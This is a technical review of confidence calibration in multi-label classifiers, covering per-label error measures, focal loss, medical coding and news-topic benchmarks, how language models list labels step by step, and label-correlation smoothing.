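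Pooling different labels can also hide calibration errors. Suppose a classifier assigns "sport" to 100 articles and "markets" to another 100, always with a probability of 0.7. If 50 of the first group and 90 of the second are correct, the pooled accuracy is 0.7 and the pooled calibration error is zero, although the confidence for each label is off by 0.2.

Ullah and colleagues tested nine models on seven datasets and found some overconfident and others underconfident, often depending on the dataset. The correction they recommend, isotonic regression on the top-ranked predictions, cut the error almost to zero in a few minutes. It applies the same rising function to every label, so it keeps their ranking unchanged and would leave both "sport" and "markets" at 0.7.

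One could instead measure the probability that the whole predicted set of labels is correct, but this becomes impractical with many labels. In *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack*, Henning, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) consider a classifier that assigns a probability of 0.99 to the right answer for each of 8,930 labels. Multiplying these probabilities gives the correct set a probability of about 10⁻³⁹. *How Confident Is Your Multi-Label Classifier?* combines several measures of confidence in a whole set with logistic regression, but its experiments use at most 25 labels, which already allow 33.5 million combinations.

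### A separate error for each label

Henning and colleagues propose a measure called ECE_ML, which gives equal weight to the cases where a classifier assigns a label and those where it does not. For each label, it works as follows:

1. Separate the predictions of 0.5 or more from those below 0.5.
2. Sort each side by probability and divide it into five groups of equal size. Use fewer groups if one side has too few predictions to put at least five in each.
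3. In each group, take the absolute gap between the average probability and the share of examples that carry the label.
4. Average the gaps, giving every group the same weight.

The overall score is the plain average over all labels. In the example with 1,000 articles, it is about 0.205.

The new groups are much less likely to contain only a few predictions than those of the standard method, which divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals. On a set of medical notes, 40% of the standard groups held ten predictions or fewer, compared with 2% of the new ones. When Henning and colleagues varied the number of groups and their minimum size, the ranking of the classifiers on news articles stayed the same.

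Small groups still inflate the error for rare labels. If predictions of 0.9 are perfectly calibrated, a group of five will show an average gap of about 0.12 by chance. The measure can also miss a classifier's failure to ever assign a label. In the example, 10 of the 1,000 articles carry the label, so a classifier that gave every article a probability of 0.01 would have almost no calibration error, even though it would never find the label.

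### Focal loss

Henning and colleagues used the measure to compare several ways of training on rare labels. The most successful was focal loss, which reduces the loss on predictions that are already confident and correct. If q is the predicted probability, the loss for one label is

- −(1 − q)^γ log q if the label is present
- −q^γ log(1 − q) if it is absent

With γ = 0, this is binary cross-entropy. The table shows the effect of γ = 2 for a label that is present.

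| Predicted probability | Binary cross-entropy | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 1.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.001 |

Raising a probability from 0.9 towards 1 now gains almost nothing, which removes much of the pressure towards extreme confidence.

Binary cross-entropy is lowest, on average, when the prediction equals the true probability, but focal loss is lowest when the prediction is closer to 0.5. With γ = 2, the prediction that minimizes focal loss is 0.69 when the true probability is 0.9, and about 0.15 when it is 0.01. With unlimited data, focal loss would therefore make a network underconfident. It improves calibration only when this pull towards 0.5 roughly cancels the overconfidence from fitting a finite training set.

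Cheng and Vasconcelos (2024), in *Towards Calibrated Multi-label Deep Neural Networks*, make the same theoretical criticism of asymmetric losses, which treat present and absent labels differently and are popular for multi-label training. Their alternative loss keeps the asymmetry but reaches its minimum only when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. They report much lower calibration error at the same accuracy.

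### Results on news topics and medical codes

RCV1 is a collection of about 800,000 news articles. It uses 103 topic labels, and each article has 3.2 of them on average. Henning and colleagues trained BERT, a language model from 2018 with about 110 million parameters, on roughly 21,000 of the articles and tested it on 781,261. The table gives averages over five runs, with errors in percentage points. Macro F1 is the F1 score averaged over the labels.

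| Training | Macro F1 | ECE_ML, all labels | Frequent labels | Rare labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary cross-entropy | 67.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 | 8.3 |
| Present labels count double | 68.7 | 9.0 | 5.5 | 9.6 |
| Present labels weighted by rarity | 67.2 | 14.8 | 6.3 | 20.4 |
| Extra copies of rare examples | 68.7 | 9.4 | 5.1 | 11.8 |
| Focal loss, γ = 2 | 68.7 | 5.4 | 3.4 | 6.3 |

Only focal loss improved both columns that cover all labels. The harm from reweighting is predictable, because if present labels count double, the best output for a label with a true probability of 0.5 is 0.67.

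MIMIC-III is much harder. The task is to assign diagnosis and procedure codes to about 53,000 hospital notes, with about 16 correct codes per note out of 8,930. Henning and colleagues compared BiomedBERT, a version of BERT trained on medical text, with PLM-ICD, a network designed for this task.

| Network and loss | Macro F1 | ECE_ML, all codes | 144 frequent codes | 877 medium codes | 7,909 rare codes |
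|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedBERT, cross-entropy | 10.6 | 3.8 | 14.4 | 16.3 | 2.2 |
| BiomedBERT, focal loss | 10.9 | 3.6 | 11.7 | 14.9 | 2.2 |
| PLM-ICD, cross-entropy | 18.0 | 5.9 | 9.6 | 14.5 | 4.9 |
| PLM-ICD, focal loss | 20.4 | 5.6 | 8.3 | 13.8 | 4.6 |

Focal loss helped again, most clearly on the frequent codes, though the overall differences are no larger than the variation between runs. The overall column also makes BiomedBERT look better calibrated than PLM-ICD, even though its errors are larger on both frequent and medium-frequency codes. Its average is lower because of the rare codes, which make up 89% of the list. The network never assigns many of them, so the easy negatives that the measure was meant to control still dominate the average. For medical codes, the columns by frequency are therefore more informative than the total.

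### Language models that list labels one at a time

A chat model usually answers a multi-label question by writing a list, such as "joy, surprise". At each step, a softmax spreads probability over the possible next words. The probability of "joy" at the first step is the probability that the model names joy first, which can differ greatly from the probability that joy is present. Suppose a model always lists both objects in the photograph of a desk and a monitor, but starts with "desk" 60% of the time. Its first-step probabilities are 0.6 for "desk" and 0.4 for "monitor", although the probability that it lists each object is 1. If it always starts with "desk", the first-step probabilities are 1 and 0.

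Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently*, examined these step-by-step probabilities in Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Their four datasets covered emotions in tweets (SemEval), emotions in online comments (GoEmotions), moral values in Reddit posts (MFRC), and a puzzle about which objects are in which box. Each prompt contained ten solved examples.

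The larger and fine-tuned models had sharply peaked distributions, with the top label often near 1 and the others near 0, even when the model went on to name some of those others. In contrast, the most common top probability for the 8-billion-parameter base model on SemEval was only about 0.4. The second-ranked label also predicted the next one poorly. When a model continued its list on SemEval, it named a different label next in 48% to 69% of cases. Models that skipped the second-ranked label never returned to it in at least 78% of cases on SemEval and 91% on GoEmotions. The probabilities gave little indication of when a list would end. The share of answers with several labels roughly followed the share of such answers among the examples in the prompt.

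Ma and colleagues conclude that the models perform a series of single-label classifications. The peaks alone do not prove this, because a model that had computed the whole list in advance could produce them too. Better evidence comes from a second experiment, in which they trained simple classifiers to predict a model's own answers from its internal state at the first label. For the 70-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model on GoEmotions, the classifiers' F1 score was 0.86 for all labels but only 0.44 for those after the first. On SemEval it fell only from 0.84 to 0.76, so how far later labels are already settled at the first label depends on the task.

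They also tested three ways to get a usable probability for each label without further training:

- Take the highest probability that the label reaches at any step of the list.
- Ask a separate question about each label, namely whether it is "reasonable" for the text.
- Ask which of two labels fits better, for every pair, and convert the results into scores relative to the answer "none".

The table compares the resulting probabilities with the share of annotators who chose each label, for the 70-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model on 200 texts per dataset. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences over all labels, so lower is better.

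| Method | GoEmotions: distance, F1 | MFRC: distance, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels in the list count as 1, others as 0 | 1.31, 0.39 | 1.07, 0.59 |
| Highest probability at any step | 1.27, 0.39 | 0.92, 0.63 |
| Separate question for each label | 1.32, 0.43 | 1.27, 0.51 |
| Comparison of every pair | 2.64, 0.41 | 2.11, 0.41 |
| Llama fine-tuned on the task, highest probability | 0.72, 0.57 | 0.54, 0.73 |
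| BERT fine-tuned on the task | 0.63, 0.64 | 0.43, 0.82 |

Taking the highest probability requires almost no extra computation but improves only modestly on the plain list. Asking about each label separately removes the competition between labels, but it did no better on distance and needs one run per label, or 8,930 runs per note on MIMIC-III. Comparing every pair of labels would take about 40 million runs per note. Fine-tuning made a much larger difference, and the small BERT model did best. Distance also needs a second measure, because easy negatives make the results look better than they are. Ma and colleagues warn that giving every label a constant probability such as 0.1 often scores well.

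### Language models with retrieved examples

Ma and colleagues tested only Llama models and acknowledge that other model families may behave differently. Henning and colleagues tested both Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (72 billion) on 5,000 RCV1 articles, first with instructions alone and then with up to 30 similar training articles and their labels in the prompt. They measured confidence either as the probability the model gave to the first word-piece of each label it wrote or as a number between 0 and 1 that the model gave when asked.

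| Model | Confidence | Instructions alone: macro F1, ECE_ML | Retrieved examples: macro F1, ECE_ML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | Word probability | 42.8, 22.0 | 62.5, 8.0 |
| Llama 3.3 | Stated number | 46.1, 19.7 | 62.5, 8.5 |
| Qwen2.5 | Word probability | 39.0, 24.7 | 62.3, 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5 | Stated number | 38.5, 28.3 | 62.8, 9.8 |

On the same articles, BERT with focal loss had a macro F1 of 67.1 and an error of 6.7. Retrieved examples therefore brought the language models close to a fine-tuned classifier, and the choice of confidence method made little difference. Neither method scores the labels that the model leaves out, so a label it nearly included cannot be distinguished from an implausible one. Llama with retrieved examples was also much slower, taking 41 hours for the 5,000 articles compared with 15 seconds for a fine-tuned network.

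BERT's lead in calibration is not secure, because it reversed on the 2,315 articles that Henning and colleagues used for development. There, the language models with retrieved examples had calibration errors of 7.1 to 8.7, slightly below the 8.8 of BERT with focal loss. The researchers had tuned the retrieval on those articles, which may explain the reversal, since the language models' macro F1 was also at least 5.9 points higher there than on the test articles. Chance could also have contributed, because there were only about four development articles per rare label.

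Both language models date from 2024, so these results are weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026. Newer work on calibrating language models does not always cover texts with several correct labels. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) adjusts the probabilities that a language model derives from examples in its prompt, but it assumes one label per text and defines confidence as the probability of the top label.

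### Labels that resemble or accompany each other

Most of these methods treat each label separately. In *Dynamic Correlation Learning and Regularization for Multi-Label Confidence Calibration*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to use relations between labels in image recognition. Their example is a network that recognizes a vase but also assigns high confidence to "potted plant" because the two look alike.

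Chen and colleagues start from label smoothing. With C classes, M of them present, the smoothed target is 1 − α for each present class and αM/(C − M) for each absent one. For two present classes out of 80 and α = 0.1, the targets are 0.9 and 0.0026. Chen and colleagues keep the 0.9 but give more of the smoothing to absent classes that resemble a present one. To measure resemblance, they train a network to produce a separate description of the image for each class and compare the descriptions. In a photograph of a vase, "potted plant" would get a higher target than "zebra".

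The table shows the pooled ECE for three multi-label networks on COCO and on 500 classes from Visual Genome, a collection of densely labelled photographs. The scale is unclear because the maximum errors in the same results exceed 100, but the methods can still be compared.

| Network and dataset | Cross-entropy | Focal loss | Label smoothing | Similarity-based smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSGRL, COCO | 4.11 | 4.73 | 1.74 | 1.50 |
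| ML-GCN, COCO | 5.07 | 5.01 | 2.17 | 1.43 |
| C-Tran, COCO | 3.68 | 3.02 | 1.87 | 1.49 |
| SSGRL, Visual Genome | 5.20 | 4.91 | 3.72 | 2.89 |
| ML-GCN, Visual Genome | 4.81 | 3.91 | 3.89 | 3.75 |
| C-Tran, Visual Genome | 4.68 | 3.92 | 2.67 | 2.48 |

Similarity-based smoothing was best throughout, but ordinary label smoothing achieved 64% to 91% of its gain over cross-entropy. Focal loss was less reliable here than on news articles and made one network worse. Pooling may partly explain this, because absent labels dominate a pooled error and focal loss tends to raise their probabilities.

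Labels can also be related by resemblance or by co-occurrence. A vase makes a classifier more likely to predict "potted plant" falsely because the two look alike, whereas a desk makes a monitor more likely to be present. Panda and Garain (2025), in *Copula Based Trainable Calibration Error Estimator of Multi-Label Classification with Label Interdependencies*, address dependence between labels more directly with a copula, a function that joins separate probabilities into a joint distribution. They use it to estimate a calibration error for all labels together, which a network can reduce during training. Henning and colleagues point out that the test covered only 20 labels, each with more than 100 examples, and that estimating copulas for thousands of rare labels remains unsolved.

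Other research uses label relations to improve accuracy without testing calibration. *SRCWDNet* (Amir, 2026) combines co-occurrence statistics with learned similarities to label satellite images, predicting the labels one after another. The network reaches 98.93% accuracy and an F1 score of 0.9365 on one dataset. If both figures count the same yes-or-no decisions, only about 8% of the labels are present, and a network that assigned no labels would be over 90% accurate.

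### Comparisons with a prior or a Bayesian method

None of these studies sets out to compare MAP training or a Bayesian network with maximum likelihood on the same multi-label data. Chen and colleagues come closest because they use label smoothing, which can again be derived from a prior. For sigmoid outputs, the prior is a separate Beta distribution (a Dirichlet distribution with two outcomes) for each class. Here, its parameters depend on how many labels the image has, so it is not strictly a prior chosen in advance.

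On this reading, adding a prior to maximum likelihood cut the pooled ECE by 49% to 58% on COCO and by 19% to 43% on Visual Genome, while mean average precision changed by at most half a point. The prior also works differently than with a softmax. Lowering the target for "desk" from 1 to 0.9 does not change the target for "monitor", which is also 0.9, and the network can still assign high confidence to both objects.

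There is less evidence on Bayesian methods. Ullah and colleagues know of only one thorough study of uncertainty with very large label sets, in which Jiang and colleagues adapted ensembles to the task. Ullah and colleagues' own comparison covers linear models, label trees and neural networks, but no method that averages over plausible weights. Henning and colleagues varied the loss and the sampling of examples, and Ma and colleagues varied the prompts and the fine-tuning, so neither study can show whether averaging over weights would help when several labels are correct.
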